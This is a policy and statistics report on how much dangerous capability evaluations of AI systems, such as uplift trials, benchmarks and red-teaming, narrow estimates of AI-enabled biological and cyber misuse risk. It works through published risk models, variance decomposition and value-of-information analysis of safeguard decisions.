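# The value of dangerous capability evaluations for estimating the risk of AI misuse

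## How misuse risk is modelled and what capability evaluations measure

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do, or help people do, things that could cause serious harm. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on new systems, most often for biological weapons and cyber attacks, and developers' safety policies tie stricter safeguards to the results. The people who act on the results mostly want to know how much harm to expect once anyone can use the system, but capability is only one of several factors that affect this.

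Suppose a trial finds that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. The trial alone is not enough to estimate how much more likely a major epidemic becomes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study from the AI policy institute GovAI, starts from nearly the same question.

### Harm as a product

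Attempts to put a number on misuse risk nearly always multiply. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as how often people start an attack, times the probability that the whole attack succeeds, times the harm if it does. Spelled out a little further for a biological attack:

*expected yearly harm = people able to attack × share of them who try in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds and spreads × harm if it does*

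"Expected" here means averaged over many imagined years, nearly all of them without an attack. If an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, although no actual year would have 1,000 deaths.

Total risk is the expected yearly harm from a type of attack, whether or not AI is involved. AI-added risk is total risk with the AI system available minus total risk without it. Intent is the rate at which people who could carry out an attack try to do so, and severity is the harm done if an attack succeeds. Uplift is the increase in people's success at a harmful task when they have the AI system, compared with existing tools such as the internet. For example, a system that only repeats what is in a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the book.

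Researchers express uplift in two units. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. Righetti uses percentage points. If success among graduates rises from 1% to 11%, the gain is 10 points and the ratio is 11. If success among trained biologists rises from 20% to 30%, the gain is also 10 points but the ratio is only 1.5. Other things equal, a group's contribution to risk is multiplied by the ratio, while the percentage-point gain times the group's size gives the number of people newly able to succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This is a sensible screening rule, but the risk can still be very small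 when the ratio is infinite.

### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti modelled only the case in which an individual or a group of at most five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a known virus and sets off an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. He estimated six factors, four of them separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering ("graduates" below), and everybody else with enough money to try.

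His main AI scenario assumes worrying results from two evaluations. In one, a randomised trial, AI access raises the share of graduates who can make the virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, graduates with AI access write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only internet access scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

| Factor | Without AI (PhDs; graduates; others) | AI scenario | What could inform it |
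|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | unchanged | Population and income data |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Laboratory uplift trial |
| Share of those who would overcome real-world obstacles | 67%; 26%; 26% | unchanged | Uplift trial on planning |
| Yearly attempts per million able people | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | No capability evaluation |
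| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | unchanged | Expert red-teaming on virus discovery |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | unchanged | Records of natural pandemics |

The figures for PhDs illustrate the multiplication. Of 150,000 people, 20% could make the virus and 67% of those would get past the practical obstacles, which leaves about 20,000. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make one attempt about every 165 years. One attempt in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.12%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the group contributes about 3,000 expected deaths a year (own arithmetic, from Righetti's central values). That is roughly three-quarters of the baseline risk, even though graduates outnumber PhDs by more than a hundred to one, which is why AI that teaches laboratory skills to graduates is a concern.

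The value in the row for real-world obstacles stays the same even though the scenario assumes an AI system that helps people plan. Righetti supposed that two effects cancel out. AI makes the obstacles easier to overcome, but the people it newly enables are on average less capable than those who could have done the laboratory work unaided.

### From ranges to a 90% interval

Each central value has a wide range around it. For PhDs, Righetti put laboratory success at 5% to 50% and yearly attempts at 0.03 to 3 per million. These are 90% intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of someone's probability distribution for a quantity. Collecting more data of the same sort would reduce an experiment's sampling error, but it does not automatically narrow these intervals, because they reflect a person's uncertainty.

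Monte Carlo simulation is the standard way to combine the ranges for each factor into an estimate of yearly harm. A computer draws one value at random from each factor's distribution, multiplies the values, records the product and repeats. Righetti ran 100,000 such draws. The products form a distribution for yearly harm, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves its 90% interval. A high draw for one factor is usually multiplied by a middling or low draw for another, so the extremes partly cancel. Multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends would instead assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction at once. For PhDs alone, that gives a range from a quarter of a death to 2.4 million deaths a year (own arithmetic), which is too wide to be useful.

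They cancel less if the factors are correlated. Reviewers pointed out to Righetti that people who succeed at the laboratory work are probably unusually able or persistent, and so more likely to manage the rest. He allowed for this by raising his estimates of the chance of overcoming real-world obstacles instead of building the correlation into the model, which kept the model simple but made it less rigorous.

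Without AI, the simulation gives a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. In the AI scenario, the chance is about 1%, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000). AI therefore adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, his estimate of total risk would reach about 50,000 deaths a year.

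The top of the 90% interval for deaths is about 240 times the bottom without AI and about 250 times the bottom with it, and the two intervals overlap along most of their length. The effect of AI is still distinguishable because the two scenarios share most of their uncertain factors. For example, both estimates rise with the number of people who want to cause an epidemic. For any given values of the shared factors, the AI scenario has several times as many deaths.

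The central figures are medians, which is why the 3,000 deaths calculated above for PhDs can exceed the 2,000 for everybody. The distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is well above its median. If it is roughly lognormal (the logarithms of its values follow a bell curve), the mean is about four times the median in both scenarios (own calculation). Comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it would prevent requires the mean.

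Raising graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, with everything else unchanged, explains only part of the sevenfold rise in the chance of an epidemic, so that rise does not answer the opening question either. This change alone raises the yearly chance from about 0.16% to about 0.47%, roughly a tripling (own arithmetic, from the central values). The rest of the rise comes from assumptions that no trial of graduates would test: that a system this helpful to graduates would also help PhDs and everyone else, and that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. The risk grows more slowly than the number of people able to make the virus and get past the obstacles, which rises from 89,000 to 981,000, because most of the newcomers belong to groups with lower intent.

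Nearly all of these inputs are judgements. Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of people and for severity, moderate for real-world obstacles, and weak for laboratory success, intent and the chance that a release spreads. His estimate of intent illustrates the method. Nobody has yet caused an epidemic on purpose, so he looked for comparisons. He got a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million people a year from past attempts at biological terrorism, and about 0.1 from publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents. Survey answers from experts and forecasters ranged up to 100 per million, but he suspected that some respondents had misread the question. He settled on 0.03 for graduates.

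Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths without AI, and 0.6% and 8,000 in the AI scenario. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which he acknowledges may have anchored them, so their agreement with him is weak confirmation. Some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same factor did not overlap. The six experts alone saw a smaller difference between the scenarios, with medians of 5,000 deaths a year without AI and 7,000 with it.

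### What each kind of evaluation measures

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorted biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies such as uplift trials.

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically. Benchmarks are cheap to run, easy to repeat and comparable across AI systems. They don't measure uplift because they involve no human user, so someone has to judge what a score implies for a person attempting the real task.

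In expert red-teaming, specialists interact with a system, often acting out a misuse attempt, to find out what harmful help it will give and whether its safeguards hold. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears and seldom check what the same people could have done with a web search. A red team can therefore show that a system gives dangerous advice, but not whether people could have managed without it.

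An uplift trial randomly gives some participants AI access and compares their success with that of the others. It is the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly, but its results depend heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI access greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Estimating Righetti's laboratory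 factor requires a laboratory trial, which is much harder to run than one at a computer. Murray and colleagues base their method on benchmarks largely because uplift trials are expensive and their results go out of date with each new generation of AI systems.

A trial's result also depends on who took part. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a novice, a trained expert and a state laboratory start with different capabilities, so the same system adds a different amount for each. Righetti's hypothetical trial tests graduates, and he extrapolates from its result when he doubles the success rate for PhDs.

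*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into stages and multiplies the chance of success at each, given success at the ones before. If the chance at one stage stays at 1%, perfect help with all the others cannot raise the overall chance above 1%. It finds that existing tests concentrate on stages where the barrier is information and largely miss those where the barrier is materials or manual skill. A model that includes only one route through a stage understates the risk when attackers can choose among several, because their chance of passing the stage is then higher than their chance by any single route.

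Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number because they conclude that the biological evidence is too thin to support one. Righetti, faced with much the same evidence, thinks that an explicit number with a wide interval helps people see which assumptions they disagree about. His interval spans a factor of about 250, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

### Cyber attacks

Models of cyber risk have the same structure but measure harm in dollars instead of deaths. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They used benchmarks instead of uplift trials, asking experts to suppose that an AI system could solve problems up to a certain difficulty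 and then estimate how likely attackers with that system would be to complete a given step. Nine human experts did this for a ransomware scenario, and language models simulating experts did so for all nine scenarios. In the Monte Carlo simulations, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

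The baseline is more certain for cyberattacks than for biological attacks because cyberattacks happen constantly and can be counted. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The upper bound is 10 times the lower bound, compared with 240 times for Righetti's interval. Their estimate of the harm that leading AI systems add when open to the public, about $68 billion a year, is much less certain. It rests on attack volumes and success rates that they chose for illustration, and it leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

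## How much a perfect measurement of uplift would narrow the risk estimate

A sceptic can accept that evaluations measure capability well and still doubt that they tell anyone much about total risk. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Expected harm is a product of several factors.
2. Capability evaluations inform only the factors that describe what attackers are able to do.
3. The other factors, mainly intent and severity, are at least as uncertain.
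4. So even a perfect evaluation would leave total risk wide open.

The first premise describes the structure that nearly all the published models share. People who design evaluations accept the second. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing the dangerous capabilities of language models, treats such a capability as a potential for harm, because actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the deployment environment and any filtering of the output. Righetti's model contains a small exception, since red-teaming on virus discovery would inform its estimate of the chance that a release spreads. The third premise is an empirical claim, and Righetti's intervals are detailed enough to test it.

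### Turning the product into a sum

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. For Righetti's model:

*ln(yearly deaths) = ln(people able to attack) + ln(attempts per able person × chance that a release spreads) + ln(deaths per epidemic)*

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a quantity is. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. So if the factors are independent, the variance of ln(yearly deaths) is the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms. "Log variance" below means the variance of a quantity's logarithm.

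For a log-normal quantity, the 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations on the log scale, which gives a conversion from the interval ratio (the top of the interval divided by the bottom):

*log variance = (ln(interval ratio) / 3.29)²*

Suppose two independent factors each have an interval ratio of 10. Their product has a ratio of about 26, and learning one factor exactly reduces that to 10. If the second factor has a ratio of 100, the product has a ratio of about 170, and learning the first factor exactly only reduces that to 100. The widest factors account for most of the total because the logarithms of the ratios are squared before they are added.

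Righetti reports an interval at three points along his chain of multiplications, so subtraction gives the variance added at each stage. Without AI, the log variance is 0.76 for the number of people able to attack, 1.67 for the yearly chance of an epidemic and 2.77 for yearly deaths. Ability therefore contributes 0.76, intent and spread together about 0.9, and severity the remaining 1.1. The table gives the same calculation for both scenarios. The arithmetic is this report's own and assumes that the factors are independent and roughly log-normal.

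| | Without AI | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | 23,000 to 405,000 | 206,000 to 4.87 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 12.75% |
| Expected deaths a year | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Share of log variance: ability | 27% | 33% |
| Share of log variance: intent and spread | 33% | 32% |
| Share of log variance: severity | 40% | 36% |
| Interval ratio for deaths | 240 | 254 |
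| Interval ratio if ability were known exactly | 107 | 94 |

The third premise is only barely true. Without AI, ability is the smallest of the three groups, though not by much, and in the AI scenario it is level with intent and spread. The sceptic's conclusion is true because the other two groups together account for about 70% of the log variance. Knowing exactly how many people could carry out an attack would narrow the estimate of yearly deaths from 2.4 orders of magnitude to 2.0, leaving the top of the range about 100 times the bottom.

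The same reasoning applies to studying any other factor alone. In the baseline, learning severity exactly would reduce the interval ratio to 70, and learning intent and spread exactly would reduce it to about 90 (own arithmetic). No single line of research makes this estimate narrow, so this limitation is not specific to capability evaluations.

These shares depend on the log-normal assumption, which fits fairly well. Under that assumption, each median should be the geometric midpoint of its interval. For the baseline, those midpoints are 97,000 people, a 0.17% chance and 2,260 deaths, close to Righetti's medians of 89,000, 0.15% and 2,000. He also attributes the width of his results mainly to intent among PhDs and to the tail of epidemic severity, which agrees with the ranking here.

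Severity fits less well. The subtraction implies that the upper bound for deaths per epidemic is about 32 times the lower bound, but Righetti's stated interval, from 100,000 to 10 million, has a ratio of 100. With the stated interval, ability's share falls to 21%, but knowing ability exactly would still roughly halve the ratio for yearly deaths, from about 530 to about 260 (own arithmetic).

Righetti's six expert reviewers gave estimates that challenge these shares more strongly. Their median bounds for the baseline were 20,000 to 238,000 people able to attack, a 0.01% to 1% chance of an epidemic, and 58 to 237,000 deaths a year. On those figures, ability accounts for 9% of the log variance and severity for 69%. Learning ability exactly would only cut the ratio of the upper to the lower bound on deaths from about 4,100 to about 2,800. In the AI scenario, their figures give ability a 16% share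 (own arithmetic). These shares are rougher than the ones from Righetti's own intervals, because each bound is a median of separate answers and the reviewers' final estimates did not have to follow the model's multiplication. Even so, the reviewers, who have the most subject knowledge, gave answers that favour the sceptic more than Righetti's did.

### Ability covers more than uplift

All of these figures overstate how much uplift studies could narrow the risk estimate, because "ability" also includes the number of people with the means to try and their chance of being stopped. Righetti gives an interval for each factor, so the calculation can be done separately for each. The results below, for graduates in the baseline, are this report's own arithmetic on the log scale, using his stated intervals.

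| Factor, for graduates | 90% interval | Interval ratio | Share of log variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 million to 40 million | 4 | 3% |
| Laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 40 | 21% |
| Getting past real-world obstacles | 10% to 70% | 7 | 6% |
| Yearly attempts per million able people | 0.003 to 0.3 | 100 | 33% |
| Chance that a release spreads | 10% to 40% | 4 | 3% |
| Deaths if it does | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 | 33% |

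Laboratory success, the factor a laboratory uplift trial addresses, accounts for about 70% of the log variance in graduates' ability. For PhDs the share is a little under half, because Righetti is more confident that many of them could do the work and less confident about how many such people there are. If the share for the whole population lies between those two, knowing laboratory success exactly would cut the interval ratio for yearly deaths from 240 to between 140 and 170, compared with 107 if ability as a whole were known exactly (own arithmetic).

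A real trial would narrow the estimate less than this, because a trial of graduates measures uplift in only one of the three groups, and PhDs account for most of the baseline risk. Even a perfect measurement of the ratio would leave the success rate itself uncertain. If AI were known to triple graduates' success rate, their rate with AI could still be anywhere from 0.3% to 12%. The success rate in each arm of the trial therefore matters as much as the comparison between them.

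Laboratory success in Righetti's model also depends on how long attackers keep trying. He estimates that of those willing to work for a month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% (90% interval 2% to 30%) for a year. The forecasters he drew on expected 63% of the successes among graduates to come from people who work for at least a year. A three-month trial is too short to measure those successes, and no trial of volunteers can show how many real attackers would keep trying for a year.

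### The cyber models

Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyber scenarios, which provide a separate test of the third premise. They used Borgonovo's delta index to measure how much each of their four factors contributes to the uncertainty in yearly losses.

To calculate the index for one factor, start with the probability distribution of total risk. Fix the factor at one of its possible values, work out the distribution again, and measure the area between the two curves. Repeat for the factor's other possible values, average the areas with the likelier values weighted more heavily, and halve the result. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

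*δ = ½ × average over x of ∫ |f(y) − f(y given x)| dy*

Here *y* is total risk, *x* is a value of the factor, and *f* is a probability density. An index of 0 means learning the factor would never change the distribution of total risk, and 1 is the highest possible value. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes that taking logarithms of the output leaves the index unchanged, so the index is the same whether risk is measured in dollars or in orders of magnitude.

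Murray and colleagues found that fixing any one factor was not enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and that all four contributed to a similar degree. A capability test most directly informs only one of them, the chance of success. Like the biological result, then, the cyber result seems to show that perfect knowledge of what an AI system lets attackers do would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

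The index is a crude measure for this question, though. Its values are not percentage shares and need not add up to 1. It responds to any change in the distribution, including a shift that does not narrow it. It also gives unequal factors similar scores. In Righetti's baseline, ability would score about 0.20 and severity about 0.25 (own arithmetic), although severity has almost 50% more log variance. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) points out that there is no general agreement that this area is the right measure of the difference between two distributions.

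Another reason for caution is that eight of the nine scenarios use estimates from simulated experts alone. Murray and colleagues could compare simulated and human experts in the ransomware scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their estimates varied less from one expert to another. The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, so indices based on human answers throughout might give more weight to attack volume and damage, and less to the chance of success.

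For cybercrime as a whole, the third premise is weaker, because the baseline doesn't have to be calculated by multiplying guesses about attackers, attempts and success rates. The $500 billion estimate that Anterola and colleagues adopt comes from an earlier study that surveyed 27 previous figures and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. A direct measurement of the total can be much more precise than a product of guesses, and this one has an interval ratio of only 10. Suppose the factor by which AI multiplies those losses is also uncertain by a ratio of 10. That factor would then account for half the log variance in total losses, and learning it exactly would cut the interval ratio from 26 to 10 (own arithmetic). A capability test would still not reveal the whole factor, since part of it comes from changes in the number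 of attacks, but better measurement of AI's effect could narrow the estimate more here than in biology.

### Narrower in ratio, wider in deaths

Righetti's AI scenario takes the results of two evaluations as given. To judge how much those results narrow the risk estimate, the fair comparison is with the estimate of someone who has not seen them and does not know which scenario is true. The AI scenario's interval ratio for deaths is slightly higher than the baseline's, but this does not show that the evaluations narrowed nothing.

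This person might give the two scenarios even odds and then learn from testing which one holds. The table shows their estimate before and after testing. I calculated the figures from log-normal curves fitted to Righetti's two intervals for deaths.

| State of knowledge | 90% interval for yearly deaths | Interval ratio | Standard deviation, in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 250 to 173,000 | about 680 | 227,000 |
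| After a reassuring result | 146 to 35,000 | 240 | 35,000 |
| After an alarming result | 1,200 to 305,000 | 254 | 316,000 |

Both results cut the interval ratio by more than half. The reassuring result also greatly narrows the range of deaths, but the alarming one widens it. High uplift means that more people could attack, and the remaining uncertainty about intent, spread and severity multiplies that larger number. For example, "10,000 deaths, give or take a factor of ten" covers a range ten times as wide as "1,000 deaths, give or take a factor of ten", although both have the same interval ratio.

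A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, says what information can be relied on to do. For an uncertain quantity *Y* and a piece of information *X*:

*Var(Y) = average of Var(Y given X) + variance of the average of Y given X*

The left side is the uncertainty about *Y* before learning *X*. The first term on the right is the remaining uncertainty after learning *X*, averaged over the possible values of *X*. The second term is the variance of the best estimate of *Y* across those values. A variance can't be negative, so the average remaining uncertainty can't exceed the original, although a particular value of *X* can still leave more uncertainty than before.

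*Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) measures the value of learning a quantity, when the only aim is an accurate estimate, by the expected fall in variance. This is the original variance minus the first term on the right. The paper applies the measure to estimates of HIV prevalence in London, to find which inputs contributed most of the uncertainty and how much extra data of a particular kind would help.

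In the even-odds example, testing reduces the log variance by 29% on average, close to ability's share in the earlier calculation. The same test, with the same prior beliefs and possible results, reduces the variance in deaths by about 2% on average (own arithmetic). Nearly all the variance in deaths comes from the far upper tail of the AI scenario, a small chance of enormous losses that depends mostly on intent and severity, and a capability test does almost nothing to rule that tail out. How much a perfect measurement would narrow the estimate therefore depends on the scale used.

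The estimates from the cyber models widen in a similar way. Murray and colleagues found that in almost every scenario the distribution of yearly losses spread out as they assumed more capable AI. Multiplying by a larger number explains only part of this. In the ransomware scenario, they rescaled the human experts' distributions by the width of the middle half to remove the effect of size, and the tails still grew heavier as capability rose. The most capable systems they asked about did not yet exist, and the experts were less sure what such systems would do. So an evaluation that finds a new level of capability can widen the risk estimate relative to its size, as well as in dollars, if past attacks are a poor guide to what attackers could do with that capability.

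A funder who judged uplift trials by whether they narrowed the range of expected deaths would count the alarming result in the example as a failure. But that result would raise the mean from about 44,000 deaths a year to about 79,000 (own arithmetic), and the mean is the figure to compare with a safeguard's cost.

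## Why information can be valuable without narrowing the estimate much

A government deciding whether to require extra safeguards needs to know whether they are likely to prevent more harm than they cost, and it can judge this without a narrow estimate of misuse risk. Developers and governments already use evaluation results for choices like this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists adding technical mitigations, restricting access, delaying deployment and investigating further. A result may settle one of these choices even if it leaves the size of the risk very uncertain. A result that narrows the estimate a good deal can also be worth nothing, if everyone would have done the same without it.

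In value-of-information analysis, information is valuable to a decision-maker only if at least one possible result would change what they do.

### Putting a price on information

Jackson and colleagues credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with first setting out the theory in detail, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. Howard defines the value of a piece of information as the most a decision-maker would pay to have it before choosing.

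The calculation compares two people with the same beliefs and options, one who chooses now and one who chooses after seeing the information. The value of the information is the difference between their average results. It has three versions, depending on what the second person sees. In the formulas, *a* is an action, *θ* is all the uncertain quantities, *NB(a, θ)* is the net benefit of the action for given values of those quantities, and *E* is an average weighted by probability.

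The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning every uncertain quantity before deciding:

*EVPI = E[ max over a of NB(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ NB(a, θ) ]*

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one quantity *φ* exactly, with the others still uncertain:

*EVPPI(φ) = E over φ of [ max over a of E[ NB(a, θ) given φ ] ] − max over a of E[ NB(a, θ) ]*

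The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from seeing the result *y* of a particular imperfect study:

*EVSI(y) = E over y of [ max over a of E[ NB(a, θ) given y ] ] − max over a of E[ NB(a, θ) ]*

The last term, the average result of the best choice available today, is the same each time. The first term is never smaller than that. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) explains why with a table that has a row for each action and a column for each possible state of the world. Picking the best entry in every column gives a total at least as high as staying in one row.

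The three values also come in a fixed order. Imagine someone who knows uplift exactly but has seen no trial. They could use the trial's known error rates to generate a fake result at random, act on it, and on average do exactly as well as someone with the real result. They can do better still by using what they know, so the EVSI of a trial that measures uplift can't exceed the EVPPI of uplift. Someone who knows everything can likewise ignore all of it except uplift, so the EVPPI can't exceed the EVPI. In symbols, for any result *y*:

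*max over a of E[ NB given y ] ≤ E[ max over a of E[ NB given φ ], given y ]*

Averaging both sides over *y* and subtracting the value of today's best choice gives EVSI ≤ EVPPI. Poh and Horvitz prove the general version, which requires that the study bear on the outcome only through the factor in question. A trial that also showed how long people keep trying before they give up would provide information about persistence as well as uplift, so its value would be at most the value of knowing both.

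The ordering is useful because EVPPI is much easier to calculate than EVSI. If even a perfect measurement of some factor is worth less than a study of it would cost, we can rule out the study without calculating its EVSI.

### A decision about safeguards

Suppose extra safeguards on an AI system cost $2 billion a year and remove 80% of the harm the AI adds. That harm equals uplift, in percentage points, multiplied by the yearly harm per point. Harm per point covers everything that a capability evaluation does not measure, mainly intent and severity.

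In this example, uplift is 0, 1 or 10 points, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Harm per point is $0.1 billion, $1 billion or $48.25 billion, with the same probabilities, and is independent of uplift. The average harm per point is $10 billion. This loosely follows Righetti's scenario, in which 10 extra points plus help with planning add about $100 billion of harm a year. The other numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the results are this report's own calculations.

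The table shows how much harm the safeguards would prevent in a year, in billions of dollars, before subtracting their cost.

| | Harm per point $0.1bn (50%) | Harm per point $1bn (30%) | Harm per point $48.25bn (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift 0 (50%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uplift 1 (30%) | 0.08 | 0.8 | 38.6 | 8 |
| Uplift 10 (20%) | 0.8 | 8 | 386 | 80 |
| Average | 0.18 | 1.84 | 88.8 | 18.4 |

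With no further information, the safeguards prevent $18.4 billion of harm on average and cost $2 billion. The government should require them, for an expected net benefit of $16.4 billion.

Now suppose the government can learn uplift before it decides. The right-hand column applies because harm per point is still uncertain. The safeguards prevent $8 billion of harm on average if uplift is 1 point and $80 billion if it is 10 points, so the government requires them in both cases, as before. If uplift is zero, they prevent nothing, so the government drops them and saves $2 billion. Zero uplift has a 50% chance, so the EVPPI of uplift is $1.0 billion a year.

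If it learns harm per point instead, the bottom row applies. At $0.1 billion per point, the safeguards prevent only $0.18 billion of harm on average, so dropping them saves a net $1.82 billion. At $1 billion per point, they prevent $1.84 billion on average, so dropping them saves a net $0.16 billion. At $48.25 billion per point, it keeps the safeguards. The EVPPI of harm per point is therefore 0.5 × 1.82 + 0.3 × 0.16, or about $0.96 billion.

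If it learns both, it knows which of the nine cells it is in, and it drops the safeguards wherever the figure is below 2. The three cells with zero uplift contribute $1.0 billion in total. At 1 point of uplift, the two cheaper cells contribute $0.29 billion and $0.11 billion. At 10 points, only the cheapest cell contributes, adding $0.12 billion. The EVPI is therefore $1.52 billion, which is less than the sum of the two separate values because they overlap: either piece of information is often enough to show that the safeguards aren't worth their cost.

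In this example, perfect knowledge of uplift is worth about two-thirds as much as knowing everything, even though it doesn't narrow the estimate much. AI-added harm has a mean of $23 billion and a standard deviation of about $95 billion, and learning uplift reduces the variance by 17% on average. Learning harm per point reduces it by 22% but is worth slightly less.

### How the cost of the safeguards changes the ranking

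Nothing about the risk changes in the next table. Only the yearly cost of the safeguards does.

| Cost of safeguards | Best choice today | Value of learning uplift | Value of learning harm per point | Value of learning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn | Require them | $0.05bn | 0 | $0.053bn |
| $2bn | Require them | $1.0bn | $0.96bn | $1.52bn |
| $20bn | Do without | $12bn | $13.8bn | $15.8bn |
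| $100bn | Do without | 0 | 0 | $11.4bn |

If the safeguards cost $0.1 billion, they are worth having even at the lowest harm per point, because they would still prevent $0.18 billion of harm on average. No finding about intent or severity could change that decision, so a perfect study of them would be worth nothing, even though it would narrow the estimate of harm more than a perfect study of uplift would.

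The safeguards cost $20 billion and prevent $18.4 billion of harm on average, so the best choice today is to do without them. Learning that uplift is 0 or 1 would confirm that choice. Learning that it is 10 would reverse it, for a gain of $60 billion. That result has a 20% chance, so the information is worth $12 billion. Like the alarming result in the previous section, learning that uplift is 10 would widen the estimate, roughly doubling the standard deviation of AI-added harm from $95 billion to $191 billion.

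Information is worth most when the decision is close. The value of measuring uplift alone and the value of measuring harm per point alone both peak when the safeguards cost as much as they are expected to save, $18.4 billion, and fall as the cost moves away from that figure. Uplift is more useful to measure when the safeguards cost less than about $2.15 billion, and harm per point is more useful above that. This is because cheap safeguards are worth dropping only if they would prevent almost no harm, which in this example is guaranteed by zero uplift but not by low harm per point.

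The last row of the table is the strongest case for the sceptic. Suppose a drastic measure cost $100 billion a year and removed the same 80% of harm. Even with uplift at 10 points, it would prevent only $80 billion of harm on average, and even with harm per point at its highest, only $89 billion. Learning just one of these quantities could not justify the measure, so it would be worth nothing. Learning both could justify it, in the one cell where it prevents $386 billion, and would be worth $11.4 billion. For a measure that expensive, an uplift study would be useless without matching work on intent and severity.

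### Sensitivity analysis measures something else

The variance shares and delta indices in the previous section come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how much a model's output depends on each input. Sensitivity analysis doesn't usually account for how people will use the output. In the safeguards example, uplift's share of the variance is 17% whatever the safeguards cost, but its decision value ranges from zero to more than $12 billion depending on that cost.

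*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) shows that if the only aim is an accurate estimate, and the loss is the square of the error, the EVPPI of an input is the expected fall in variance that Jackson and colleagues use. Dividing that fall by the total variance gives the first-order Sobol' index, a standard sensitivity measure. Ranking research by how much variance it removes is therefore already a value-of-information analysis, but for someone who wants to publish an accurate estimate rather than for a government choosing safeguards.

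Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticized the usual sensitivity measures in medical research for considering only how likely new information was to change a treatment decision, and not how much the change would help. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, pointed out that the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) combines the two, since it equals the probability that the decision changes multiplied by the average gain when it does.

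The value of information depends on both how likely it is to change a decision and how much the change saves. In the safeguards example, if the safeguards cost $2 billion, learning the harm per point has an 80% chance of changing the decision, while learning the uplift has only a 50% chance. Learning the uplift is still worth more, because each change it leads to saves $2 billion, compared with an average of $1.2 billion for changes from learning the harm per point.

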